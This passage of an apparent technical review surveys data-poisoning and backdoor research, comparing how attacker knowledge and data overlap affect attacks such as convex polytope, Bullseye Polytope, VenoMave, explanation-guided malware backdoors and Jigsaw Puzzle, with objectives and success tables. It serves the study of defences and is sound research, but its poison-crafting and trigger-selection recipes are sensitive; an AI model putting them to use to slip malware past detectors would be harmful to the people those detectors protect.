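On malware, the attack was least effective when the attacker could not see all the features. Actual success was 12% when the attacker could read 60% of them and 3% when the attacker could read 20%. Perceived success stayed above 75% in both cases, so the attacker could not tell from the surrogate that most attempts would fail. Submitting every attempt would have helped little, since potential success was 13% and 5%.

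Not knowing the algorithm reduced the attack's success less. The actual success rate was 33% when the surrogate used a different training method for a linear model, and 35% when the attacker did not know the SVM's settings.

The researchers suggested that keeping features secret is the most promising defence for linear classifiers. Part of the reason may be that a linear SVM gives every feature its own weight, so a surrogate trained without a feature has no information about that feature's weight and gives a wrong estimate of the target's distance from the boundary. Training on a second sample of apps from the same distribution, however, produces roughly similar weights. The comparison also depends on the amounts chosen, because hiding 40% of the features is a severe restriction and there is no obvious way to determine how much missing data would be equally severe.

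The result was different for images, where the researchers hid features by cropping the edges of the attacker's pictures. The actual success rate was 63% with 39% of each image hidden and 71% with 66% hidden, compared with 70% for full knowledge. The edges of a photo usually contain little that identifies the object, and a network can learn much the same thing from the centre.

Suciu and colleagues also concluded that keeping the training examples secret "provides limited resilience". That fits their image results, where the attacker always had at least 70% of the victim's set, but understates the effect on malware, where the smaller disjoint sample cut actual success by more than half. The study varied one kind of knowledge at a time, so it can't show how the losses combine for an attacker who lacks both the data and some of the features, as an outsider attacking a commercial detector usually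 would.

### Surrogates for an indiscriminate attack

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied poisoning meant to raise a model's overall error. Their attacker knows the features but not the victim's data or learning algorithm, a combination the 2017 settings did not include. The attacker solves the two-level problem on substitute data, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's, and cannot query the victim.

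In the main experiment, the victim learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 500 images. The attacker added up to 125 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of up to 20%, and used 1,000 more images for validation. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits. For their evasion experiments, they state that the surrogate and the victim trained on different sets of 5,900 images each. They don't say this for poisoning, but the training sets were probably different there too, because a surrogate of the victim's own type with identical data should reproduce the full-knowledge result, and most of the results differ.

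The victims were four types of model, each with weak and strong regularisation. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it smoother and less complex. Three types were linear, and the fourth was an SVM with a curved boundary (an RBF kernel). The table gives the victim's test error at a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Victim | No poison | Full knowledge | Surrogate of the victim's own type | Surrogate: strongly regularised logistic regression |
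|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 4% | 34% | 29% | 40% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 4% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Logistic regression, weak | 4% | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| Logistic regression, strong | 5% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Ridge classifier, weak | 5% | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| Ridge classifier, strong | 5% | 32% | 30% | 31% |
| RBF SVM, weak | 3% | 37% | 42% | 4% |
| RBF SVM, strong | 3% | 14% | 13% | 4% |

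When the surrogate was the same type of model as the victim, the average error was 26.4%, compared with 27.1% for full knowledge. The researchers repeated the experiment on photos of famous people's faces, with 300 training images, and both averages were about 40%. If the training sets were indeed separate, not having the victim's data barely weakened this attack, as Xiao and colleagues had found for PDF malware.

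Choosing the wrong type of model could matter far more. Poison made on strongly regularised logistic regression worked on every linear victim and had almost no effect on the RBF SVMs. To explain such differences, Demontis and colleagues used gradient alignment. The gradient of the validation loss is the direction in which moving a poisoned example $x$ raises the loss fastest. The attacker can calculate it for the surrogate ($\nabla_x\hat{L}$) but needs the one for the victim ($\nabla_x L$). The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

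$$R=\frac{(\nabla_x\hat{L})^{\top}\,\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x\hat{L}\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2}$$

For a small move, $R$ is the increase in the victim's loss from following the surrogate, as a fraction of the greatest possible increase. At $R=1$ the attacker loses nothing by using the surrogate, and at $R=0$ the move doesn't change the victim's loss. Alignment tended to be better when the surrogate's regularisation matched the victim's, and the researchers advised attackers to find out how strongly the victim regularises its model.

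Alignment was a weak predictor for poisoning. Its correlation with the ratio of the surrogate attack's error to the full-knowledge error was 0.31 on both datasets, compared with 0.91 for evasion attacks on digits. The formula holds only for small moves, and a poisoned example may move a long way from its starting point.

The researchers also measured how much a surrogate's loss varies when it trains on a fresh sample from the same distribution. In the poisoning experiments, the loss was fairly stable for most models. This helps explain why substitute data worked so well, since a different sample gave the attacker nearly the same problem. In the evasion experiments, they cut the surrogate's data to a fifth, and the strongly regularised surrogates remained about as effective. They report no such test for poisoning, so the results don't show how small the substitute set could be.

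Poison crafted on several of the surrogates did more damage than poison crafted with full knowledge. Using strongly regularised logistic regression as the surrogate raised the weakly regularised linear SVM's error to 40%, while an attacker who knew that SVM and its data raised it to only 34%. The search for poison stops at the first good solution it finds, and a smoother surrogate can lead it to a better one. These results show more strongly than Suciu and colleagues' image results that knowing more does not always make an attack more successful. They also mean that a full-knowledge experiment gives an upper bound on the damage only if the attacker finds the best possible poison.

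Random forests and neural networks were much harder to damage. No surrogate raised a random forest's error on digits above 6% or a neural network's above 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggested that such models can fit the poisoned images without changing how they classify other images. But the study included no full-knowledge attack on either kind of model for comparison, so a poor match between surrogate and victim could also explain the low error.

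## 2019 and 2020: deep networks when half or none of the data is shared

Demontis and colleagues did little damage to neural networks when they tried to raise their overall error. A targeted attack succeeds if the network gives just one particular wrong answer, and in 2019 Zhu and colleagues found that five altered images were often enough to cause this in a deep network the attacker had never seen. They and later researchers also tested targeted attacks when the attacker's networks and the victim's were trained on different images.

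### Why matching one feature vector transfers badly

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision in 2018 for an attacker who knows the victim's feature extractor exactly. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the class it wants the target to end up in, and solves

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2+\mu\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2$$

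Here $x_p$ is the poison, $x_t$ is the target image, $\phi$ is the feature extractor, and $\mu$ is a positive number that balances the two terms. The first term keeps the poison looking like the base image, so a human gives it the base image's label. The second pulls the poison's feature vector towards the target's.

Feature collision works badly when the attacker does not know $\phi$, because a match on one network does not guarantee a match on another. The attacker can try to match on several surrogates at once, but then all the entries of the feature vector, which can number in the hundreds or thousands, must agree on every surrogate. Zhu and colleagues found that this search tends to make the target visible in the poison. In one example, the faint shape of a fish appeared in photos of hooks, where a human checking the labels would notice it.

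Placing poisons close to the target is also not enough. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier in two dimensions. The two training points nearest the target are poisons, yet the classifier still labels the target correctly because its boundary runs between the target and the poisons. A linear classifier labels the target according to which side of the boundary it is on, unlike the classifier in the earlier case of the colleague's photo, which copied the label of the nearest example.

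### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues instead proposed the convex polytope attack, which places several poisons around the target. The convex polytope of a set of points contains the points and every weighted average of them. For three points, it is a triangle.

A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its score at an average of several points is the average of its scores at those points. If "ship" outscores every other class at all five poisons, it outscores them everywhere in the poisons' polytope. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

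Suppose there is only one feature, with poisons at −3 and 3 and the target at 0. Any linear classifier that labels both poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship". The attack still works if the victim's feature extractor puts the target at 1 instead. The poisons can be quite far from the target, which makes it easier to keep them looking like ships.

To find such poisons, the attacker solves

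$$\min_{\{c_{ij}\},\{x_j\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\bigl\lVert t_i-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,p_{ij}\bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i\rVert^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}=1,\quad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad\lVert x_j-b_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the number of surrogates, and $t_i$ is the target's feature vector on surrogate $i$.
- $k$ is the number of poisons, $x_j$ is poison $j$, and $b_j$ is the unaltered image it comes from.
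- $p_{ij}$ is the feature vector of poison $j$ on surrogate $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of that poison in the average for that surrogate.
- $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change.

The numerator is the squared distance between the target and a point in the polytope. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector stops surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum. Because each surrogate has its own weights, the target may be in a different part of the polytope on each one.

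The attacker holds the images fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate, then holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels slightly, cutting back any change larger than $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues repeated these two steps up to 4,000 times per target.

The geometry makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Five points span at most four dimensions, so in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, the target will almost never lie exactly inside their polytope on an unknown network. Zhu and colleagues argue that lying close to the polytope can be enough, and that the region close to a whole polytope is larger than the region close to a single poison. Their argument also depends on the victim learning the poisons' labels. In the experiments, the researchers chose training settings that made the victims fit their small fine-tuning sets very closely, and the researchers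 considered this normal practice.

### Several surrogates and dropout

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained 18 surrogates, three for each of six network architectures. The three differed in their rate of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The attacker left dropout on while making the poison, so each surrogate behaved like a slightly different network at every step. This has a similar effect to adding many more surrogates, without using extra memory.

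The attacker and the victims trained their feature extractors on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victims then trained only a linear classifier on the separate fine-tuning set of 500 images, 50 per class. The attacker altered five of the ship images in this set so that the victim would label one frog photo a ship. The researchers repeated the attack for 50 frog photos and eight victim architectures, two of which were not among the surrogates.

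The convex polytope attack had a success rate near or above 50% against most victims, while feature collision on the same 18 surrogates did not exceed 50% against any victim.

### Bullseye Polytope: moving the target to the centre

The convex polytope objective is zero once the target is inside the polytope, so minimizing it doesn't move the target further in. In the one-feature example, the objective is zero for a target at 2.9, just as it is for a target at 0, but a shift of 0.2 on the victim's network could push the target at 2.9 out of the polytope.

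*Bullseye Polytope* removes this weakness by giving every poison the same weight:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\bigl\lVert t_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_{ij}\bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i\rVert^2}$$

The limit on pixel changes stays the same. The average of the poisons' feature vectors now has to match the target's, which puts the target at the centre of the polytope, although individual poisons can still be far from it. Feature collision pulls each poison towards the target separately, so Zhu and colleagues were mistaken in describing it as the equal-weight case of their own objective.

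To check that centring was what helped, the researchers compared equal weights with nine fixed sets of unequal weights. The attack generally worked better the more equal the weights were, especially against architectures that were not among the surrogates. Fixing the weights also means the attacker doesn't have to search for them. A run of 4,000 steps took 47 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 minutes for the convex polytope attack.

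A single point is harder to hit than a region when dropout keeps changing the surrogates. The variant BP-3x therefore averages each poison's features over three random dropout patterns at every step, and BP-5x averages over five. When the surrogates and victims were trained on the same images, BP-3x succeeded an average of 7.44 percentage points more often over the run than the convex polytope attack.

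*Bullseye Polytope* includes results from a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which suggest that the attack depends on having several surrogates. In the benchmark, the attacker had only one network. The attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used that exact network, 10% when the victim's network had the same architecture but different parameters, and 6% to 9% on other architectures. All the networks had trained on the same standard dataset, so missing data cannot explain the drop. In *Bullseye Polytope*'s own experiments, with 18 surrogates and about the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 33% of the time against networks the attacker had not used. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so the number of surrogates does not explain the whole gap.

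The main experiments use the looser limit of 0.1, which leaves noticeable noise in the poisons, so calling them "clean-label" is generous. The attacker also needs the exact photo that the victim will later classify. The researchers relaxed this requirement by averaging the features of five photos of the same car, taken from different angles. The victim then misclassified 49.56% of photos from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than when the attacker used one photo.

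### Clean images that the attacker never sees

When an attack failed, the main reason was usually that the victim's fine-tuning set contained frog images very close to the target. The classifier therefore still recognised the target as a frog, and sometimes labelled a few of the poisons as frogs too. This resembles the earlier case of the colleague's photo at distance 3.

Using ten poisons instead of five raised the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 42.5% to 57.75%. The value of its objective generally stayed the same, so the extra poisons did not help by surrounding the target any better. The researchers attribute the improvement to more poisons being more likely to outnumber the nearby frogs.

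The attacker had no access to these frog images in any of the experiments, including those with "full" overlap. In both papers, overlap refers only to the data that trained the feature extractor. The attacker never used the victim's 500 fine-tuning images, apart from the five it altered. Even at 100% overlap, therefore, the attacker did not know all of the training data, and reducing the overlap to 0% removed only its access to the feature extractor's training images.

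This kind of overlap matters if the victim trained its own feature extractor on private data. If the victim downloaded a public one, the attacker can download it too and doesn't need surrogates to predict the feature space.

### Results at full, half and zero overlap

Zhu and colleagues ran the overlap test described earlier, with one attacker sample and three groups of victims, using 12 surrogates from four architectures. The paper gives the success rates only in a graph. At zero overlap, the poisons still transferred to some victims, including some with architectures not among the surrogates. They worked better on large networks such as DenseNet121 than on small ones such as MobileNetV2, and the researchers suggested this was because large networks fit their training data more closely.

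*Bullseye Polytope* gives more figures. Its overlap test used the 18-surrogate set-up, with five poisons, a fine-tuning set of 500 images and eight victim architectures. The table shows average success rates over the victims:

| Overlap | Attacker's images in each class | Victim's images in each class | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope | BP-3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 4,800 | 1 to 4,800 | 37.25% | 42.5% | 47.25% |
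| 50% | 1,201 to 3,600 | 1 to 2,400 | Graph only | 5.82 points above convex polytope | 8.56 points above convex polytope |
| 0% | 2,401 to 4,800 | 1 to 2,400 | 20–25% | 20–25% | Graph only |

The figures for full overlap come from runs of 800 steps, while the margins at 50% are averages over the whole run.

With no shared data, the attack worked on about one target in four or five, even though the attacker supplied only five images and knew neither the victim's parameters nor any of its other training data. An attacker who would accept any of several targets might well succeed, but one who needs a particular photo misclassified would usually fail.

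Centring helped at 50% overlap but barely helped at 0%. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that centring protects against small differences between feature spaces. If the target lands far outside the polytope on the victim's network, its position inside the polytope on the surrogates makes no difference.

In the table, success falls by about half between full and zero overlap, but some of that drop may be due to smaller training sets. The surrogates and victims trained on 48,000 images each at full overlap, and on 24,000 in the other two rows. Comparing 50% with 0% overlap avoids this problem, and the researchers describe the success rates at 0% as much lower.

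The results also come from a single pair of classes. When the researchers tested BP-3x on all 90 pairs, with five targets each and full overlap, the average success rate was 40.83%, compared with 47.25% for getting frogs labelled as ships. The rate was only 16% when the attacker wanted the target labelled as an airplane. The rate at zero overlap may therefore be lower for other classes.

Even within a class, some targets are much easier to attack than others. When Xu and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, a clean model had given the attacker's label an average probability of 4.3% for targets where the attack succeeded and 0.1% for targets where it failed. With only 50 targets, a few easy ones can noticeably shift the success rate. Testing each target on eight victims gives 400 results, but they are not independent, because all eight victims receive the same five poisons.

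Neither paper tested overlap for victims that fine-tune the whole network. That setting is harder for the attacker because the feature space changes while the victim trains on the poison, and the basic convex polytope attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues raised the rate above 60% on architectures included among the surrogates by surrounding the target in several layers at once. However, the surrogates had trained on the same images as the victims.

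### VenoMave: no visible loss on spoken digits

*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) used the Bullseye Polytope objective to attack speech recognition. The system it attacked divides a recording into short overlapping frames. A neural network estimates which part of which word each frame belongs to, and a decoder finds the most probable sequence of words. To make the system transcribe "eight" as "nine", the attacker has to change the network's output for a series of frames, so VenoMave treats each frame as a separate target and surrounds it with poison frames that carry the desired label.

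The victim trains the entire system from scratch on the poisoned data, so the poison also changes the feature extractor. The attacker therefore trains new surrogates on the current poison at the start of each round, then adjusts the poison to suit them. In tests on 30 recordings of single digits, an attacker who knew the training data and settings succeeded on 13 with one surrogate, 23 with two and 26 with eight.

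The poison made up 0.17% of the training audio by duration. The attacker changed only a fraction of a second in each poisoned file, but poisoned an average of 388 of the 8,623 training recordings, or about 4.5%.

For the overlap test, Aghakhani and colleagues divided the 112 speakers in the training data into two halves. The attacker trained its surrogates on one half. The victims used a different network and different training settings:

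| Victim's speakers | Overlap (share of the victim's speakers) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The other 56 | 0% | 26 of 30 (86.67%) |
| All 112 | 50% | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The attacker succeeded on only two more targets without any of the victim's data, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for 24 successes out of 30 runs from about 63% to 90%, and the other result falls well within it.

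The victim with all 112 speakers also had twice as many clean recordings as the other victim, but the researchers gave both the same poison. They suggested that this might explain the lower rate. If so, dilution of the poison caused the gap and could have masked any benefit the attacker got from the shared speakers.

In an earlier experiment, the attacker had all of the victim's training data, and the victim used the same network and settings as in the overlap test. The attack also succeeded on 26 of 30 targets in that experiment. There is therefore no sign that missing data greatly weakens VenoMave, although 30 targets are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

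It is unclear why the speech attack held up so much better than the image attacks. The speech networks were small, with at most about 100,000 parameters, and only had to distinguish eleven words. The poison was spread over hundreds of recordings instead of five images, and it influenced the victim's feature extractor. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

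### What a fair overlap test holds fixed

Several of these comparisons change more than the overlap:

| Comparison | Victim's clean data | Attacker's sample | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope: 50% (victim's images 1,201 to 3,600) and 0% | Same size | Same images | Same |
| Convex polytope: 50% (victim's images 1 to 4,800) and 0% | Twice as large at 50% | Same images | Same in the fine-tuning set |
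| Bullseye Polytope: 50% and 0% | Same images | Same size | Same |
| Bullseye Polytope: 100% and 50% | Twice as large at 100% | Twice as large at 100% | Same in the fine-tuning set |
| VenoMave: 50% and 0% | Twice as large at 50% | Same recordings | About half as high at 50% |

More clean data usually gives the victim a better feature extractor, which may be easier or harder to attack. If the poison goes into the same set, more clean data also dilutes it. A test can avoid the dilution by increasing the poison in proportion, but the result then applies to an attacker who can submit more examples.

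Suciu and colleagues found, using two disjoint samples of malware, that the size of the attacker's sample affects the quality of the surrogates even when none of the data is shared. A test of overlap should therefore keep both the sample size and the surrogates' architectures the same. Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates from six architectures in their main experiment but 12 from four in the overlap test, so a difference between the two could come from either the data or the surrogates.

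Training settings can cause the same confusion. *SAGE* (2026) uses a single training recipe for all the backdoor attacks in its defence experiments, so that differences in the results reflect the attack and the defence. An overlap test should also use the same training recipe and the same targets throughout.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, found a simple way to keep the sizes constant. They studied evasion attacks, but their method would also suit poisoning. They defined the overlap as

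$$\frac{|\mathcal{D}_S\cap\mathcal{D}_V|}{\max(|\mathcal{D}_S|,|\mathcal{D}_V|)}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the surrogate's training set, $\mathcal{D}_V$ is the victim's, and the bars stand for the number of examples. Each model always trains on half of the available data. At 0% overlap, the surrogate gets one half and the victim the other. At 100%, both get the same half and the rest goes unused. In between, at 25%, 50% and 75%, they share part of their data. The surrogate and the victim have the same architecture, and the researchers averaged five runs with different random splits.

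This equals the share of the victim's data that the attacker holds when the two sets are the same size, but it can differ when they are not. For example, an attacker with all 10,000 of a victim's examples and 10,000 others would hold 100% of the victim's data but have an overlap of 50%.

Even with the sizes held constant, Richards and colleagues did not find a consistent pattern. They measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy and calculated its correlation with the share of common data:

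| Dataset | Correlation between shared data and success |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of larger images) | 0.82 |

The negative figure for CIFAR-10 means that the attack tended to do better with less shared data. The researchers had no explanation for this. They were also varying how many classes the two models shared. On the two datasets with 100 classes, results differed much more between runs when the models shared few classes. A correlation also doesn't measure how much success changes, since a tiny but steady increase can produce a figure near 1.

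The pattern became more regular when the researchers modified the attack to hide randomly chosen output classes of the surrogate while computing how to alter the input. This made the result depend less on any one class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the modified attack's success depended little on the number of shared classes and rose with the share of common data. The effect of overlap evidently depends on the attack, so these results cannot be used to predict how overlap would affect poisoning.

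The *Bullseye Polytope* experiment lacks only one condition of this design, a run with 100% overlap. Its victims trained on images 1 to 2,400 of each class, so training the surrogates on those same images would add that condition without changing any of the sizes. The experiment also used one fixed split for each level of overlap, as Zhu and colleagues did, so neither experiment shows how much the results depend on which images the victims and surrogates got.

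### Different images from the same source

The CIFAR-10 tests split one collection between attacker and victim, as Xiao and colleagues did with PDF files, so they measure only the loss from not having the victim's particular examples. Even at "zero overlap", the attacker's images came from the same distribution as the victim's. The success rate of 20% to 25% is therefore probably optimistic for an attacker who has to collect images elsewhere, unless that attacker can use more poisons or better surrogates.

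VenoMave's split is slightly more demanding because it separates speakers, so the attacker has no recordings of the voices in the victim's clean data. But all the speakers read the same eleven words in a quiet room for the same research corpus. The mismatch would be larger if the attacker had recordings of telephone calls, or if the substitute data came from different classes, a case that Zeng and colleagues studied in 2022.

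## 2020 to 2022: attackers with a small fraction of the data or a separate sample

In most of the overlap tests on deep image networks, the attacker had five poisoned images and wanted one particular photo misclassified. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers also studied attackers with limited data and broader aims, such as getting any malicious program that carries a trigger past a detector, or making a model fail on a group of similar inputs. Some of these attackers did almost as well as they would have with access to all the data.

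### Feature importance from a fifth of the data

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that anybody can upload to shared scanning platforms. Antivirus engines label the files, so an attacker can choose the files but not their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) presents a clean-label backdoor for this situation. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them. A detector that trains on these programs learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software and later lets through malware that carries it.

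The trigger is a small set of features with fixed values. To choose them, the attacker trains a surrogate and applies SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one file into a contribution from each feature. Positive contributions push towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign". In the most effective version, the attacker ranks each feature $j$ by its total importance over the $n$ files it holds:

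$$I_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\phi_j(x_i)\rvert$$

Here $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the output for file $x_i$. For each top-ranked feature, the attacker then picks the value $v$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{c_v}+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=v}\lvert\phi_j(x_i)\rvert$$

where $c_v$ is the number of files with that value. This favours common values that the model does not strongly associate with either class, so the poison has little existing evidence to overcome.

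The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features per program. The main victim model was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They measured detection only on malware that a clean model detects, so the rate starts at 100%. An attacker with full knowledge cut the detection of triggered malware to below 3%, using 6,000 poisoned programs (a poisoning rate of 1%) and a trigger of eight features.

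They then gave the attacker only 20% of the victim's training set (120,000 programs), along with the victim's architecture. With a 16-feature trigger and the same poisoning rate, the detection rate differed by only about four percentage points from when the attacker had the whole set.

### Why a sample is enough for an average

A feature's importance is a total over many files, so ranking features by it is the same as ranking them by an average. Suppose the contribution of one feature varies between files with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over a random subset of $n$ files typically differs from the average over all $N$ files by

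$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}}$$

If the attacker has 120,000 of the victim's 600,000 files, the typical difference is about $0.0026\sigma$. If the attacker instead had 120,000 files from the same distribution but none of the victim's, the minus sign would become a plus and the typical difference would be $0.0032\sigma$. For a statistic of this kind, sample size matters much more than overlap. The attacker can also tolerate some error, because choosing the 17th most important feature instead of the 16th would probably weaken the attack only slightly.

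The formula leaves out the error from the surrogate itself, whose SHAP values change when it trains on less data. Rare values are also harder to estimate than averages. Another version of Severi and colleagues' attack looks for the least common value of each feature. If a value occurs in 5 of the 600,000 files, a random fifth of the files has a 33% chance of containing none of those 5. Severi and colleagues tested limited data only with the version that favours common values, and they did not test a disjoint sample.

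### Several limits at once

Most of the 2,351 features are hard to set to a chosen value in a working program. Severi and colleagues found 17 they could control, and their weakest attacker could use only those. This attacker had 20% of the training set and used a neural network as a surrogate for the victim's LightGBM model. The attacker's trigger copied a combination of values already common in harmless programs, which made the poison harder to detect but less effective. The attack lowered detection of triggered malware by about 10.8 points at a poisoning rate of 1% and about 40 points at 4%.

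Missing data explains little of this weakness. In the researchers' tests of defences, an attacker with full knowledge, using the same kind of trigger and the same 17 features, lowered detection by only 16.8 points at 1%. The missing data and the wrong surrogate together therefore reduced the attack's effect by about six points. The restriction to 17 features and the less conspicuous trigger account for most of the gap between the limited attacker and the unrestricted one.

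All of these attackers knew which features the victim's detector used. Severi and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is an important one because, when Suciu and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors, hiding the features from the attacker weakened the attack more than hiding the training data did.

### A backdoor for one malware family

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anybody else's malware. Their trigger is meant to work only on the attacker's own family of programs, in combination with features those programs already share. The attacker looks for a trigger $m$ that minimises

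$$\lambda_1\ell_T+\lambda_2\ell_R+\lambda_3\ell_B+\lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first three terms measure the surrogate's loss on triggered apps. The loss $\ell_T$ is low if the surrogate labels the attacker's malware family benign, $\ell_R$ is low if it labels other malware malicious, and $\ell_B$ is low if it labels benign apps benign. The last term keeps the trigger small, and the weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set how much each term counts. This is another two-level problem, and the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the surrogate.

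The narrower aim made the backdoor harder to find. MNTD, a defence that inspects trained models, scored 0.919 against the attack of Severi and colleagues but at most 0.566 against Jigsaw Puzzle, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *PBP*, a later paper on repairing malware detectors, presents a way to mitigate Jigsaw Puzzle using a small portion of the training data.

The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps, and the victim trained on 67% of them, or about 100,000. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, which is about 100 benign apps with the trigger. The researchers tried three malware families and varied how much of the victim's training set the attacker could use:

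| Family | Share of the victim's training set | Features in the trigger | Success on the attacker's family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 100% | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Mobisec | 20% | 14 | 92.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobisec | 10% | 14 | 95.0% | 19.4% |
| Leadbolt | 100% | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Leadbolt | 20% | 4 | 77.7% | 1.9% |
| Leadbolt | 10% | 6 | 75.0% | 1.9% |
| Tencentprotect | 100% | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
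| Tencentprotect | 20% | 49 | 90.6% | 49.0% |
| Tencentprotect | 10% | 40 | 49.4% | 21.5% |

The attacker wants a high success rate for its own malware family and a low one for other malware. With less data, the trigger became less effective for the attacker's family, but it did not protect much more of the other malware. This is a little surprising, because a tenth of the training set contains only about 1,000 malicious apps from 400 families, and many of the smaller families must have been missing.

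A different balance between the two aims may explain some of the lost success. When Yang and colleagues changed only the weights for another family, Airpush, the success rate rose from 74% to 91% on that family and from 12% to 42% on other malware. With 10% of the data, the attack for Tencentprotect may have become more selective but less effective, and different weights might recover part of the loss. Leadbolt's triggers also shrank to four and six features. In a separate experiment with the full training set, a six-feature trigger for Leadbolt succeeded only 79.1% of the time, which the researchers attributed to its small size.

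The researchers retrained the victim five times with the same trigger for each row, so the results don't measure how much the attack's success depends on which tenth of the data the attacker holds.

### Poisoning a region of the data

Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker a disjoint sample, which they call auxiliary data. Its aim is to make the victim fail on a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs, while the model works normally elsewhere. The attack succeeds on new, unaltered members of the group, so nobody has to add a trigger to them. It proceeds as follows:

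1. The attacker trains a surrogate on the auxiliary data and records the vector that its last layer produces for each example.
2. It reduces these vectors to ten dimensions and sorts them into 100 clusters, each with a centre. Any other input belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. It chooses one cluster to attack.
4. It copies auxiliary examples from that cluster, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training data.

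This is not a clean-label attack, because the attacker has to control the labels of its own examples. The researchers measured target damage, the rise in the error rate on test inputs from the chosen group:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\bigl(f_p(x)\ne y\bigr)-\mathbb{1}\bigl(f(x)\ne y\bigr)\;\middle|\;x\in\text{group}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is the model trained with the poison, $f$ is the model trained without it, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. The rate $\alpha$ in the next table is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the group, not of the training set. The figures are averages over the five groups with the most damage, in percentage points:

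| Dataset and victim | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult (income from census data), small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large network, all layers trained | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| UTKFace (gender from face photos), last layer trained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
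| IMDB (opinion of film reviews), last layers trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| IMDB, all layers trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

For the large networks, $\alpha=1$ meant adding about 181 poisoned examples to the victim's 25,000 clean ones on CIFAR-10, 38 to 7,000 on UTKFace and 136 to 12,500 on IMDB. The poisoned examples made up about 0.7%, 0.5% and 1.1% of the whole training set. The error on inputs outside the attacked groups rose by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on UTKFace and 0.5 on IMDB.

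These are the best cases for the attacker, because the researchers picked the five groups after measuring the damage. A real attacker has to choose a group before the victim trains. An attacker could first test the attack on its surrogate model, but the paper does not report how well that would identify the vulnerable groups.

The results also do not show how much less damage an attacker does without the victim's real training set, because no attacker in the study had it. In one test, the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and built its clusters from the vectors of a different network. The average damage on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points at $\alpha=1$, and doubling the poison raised it only to 16.1. Adding more poison evidently does not help much if the attacker's clusters differ from the groups the victim's network has learned to distinguish.

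An attacker can also define a group by known attributes instead of clusters. On UCI Adult, one such attack at $\alpha=2$ lowered accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. Attacks on clusters usually had larger effects.

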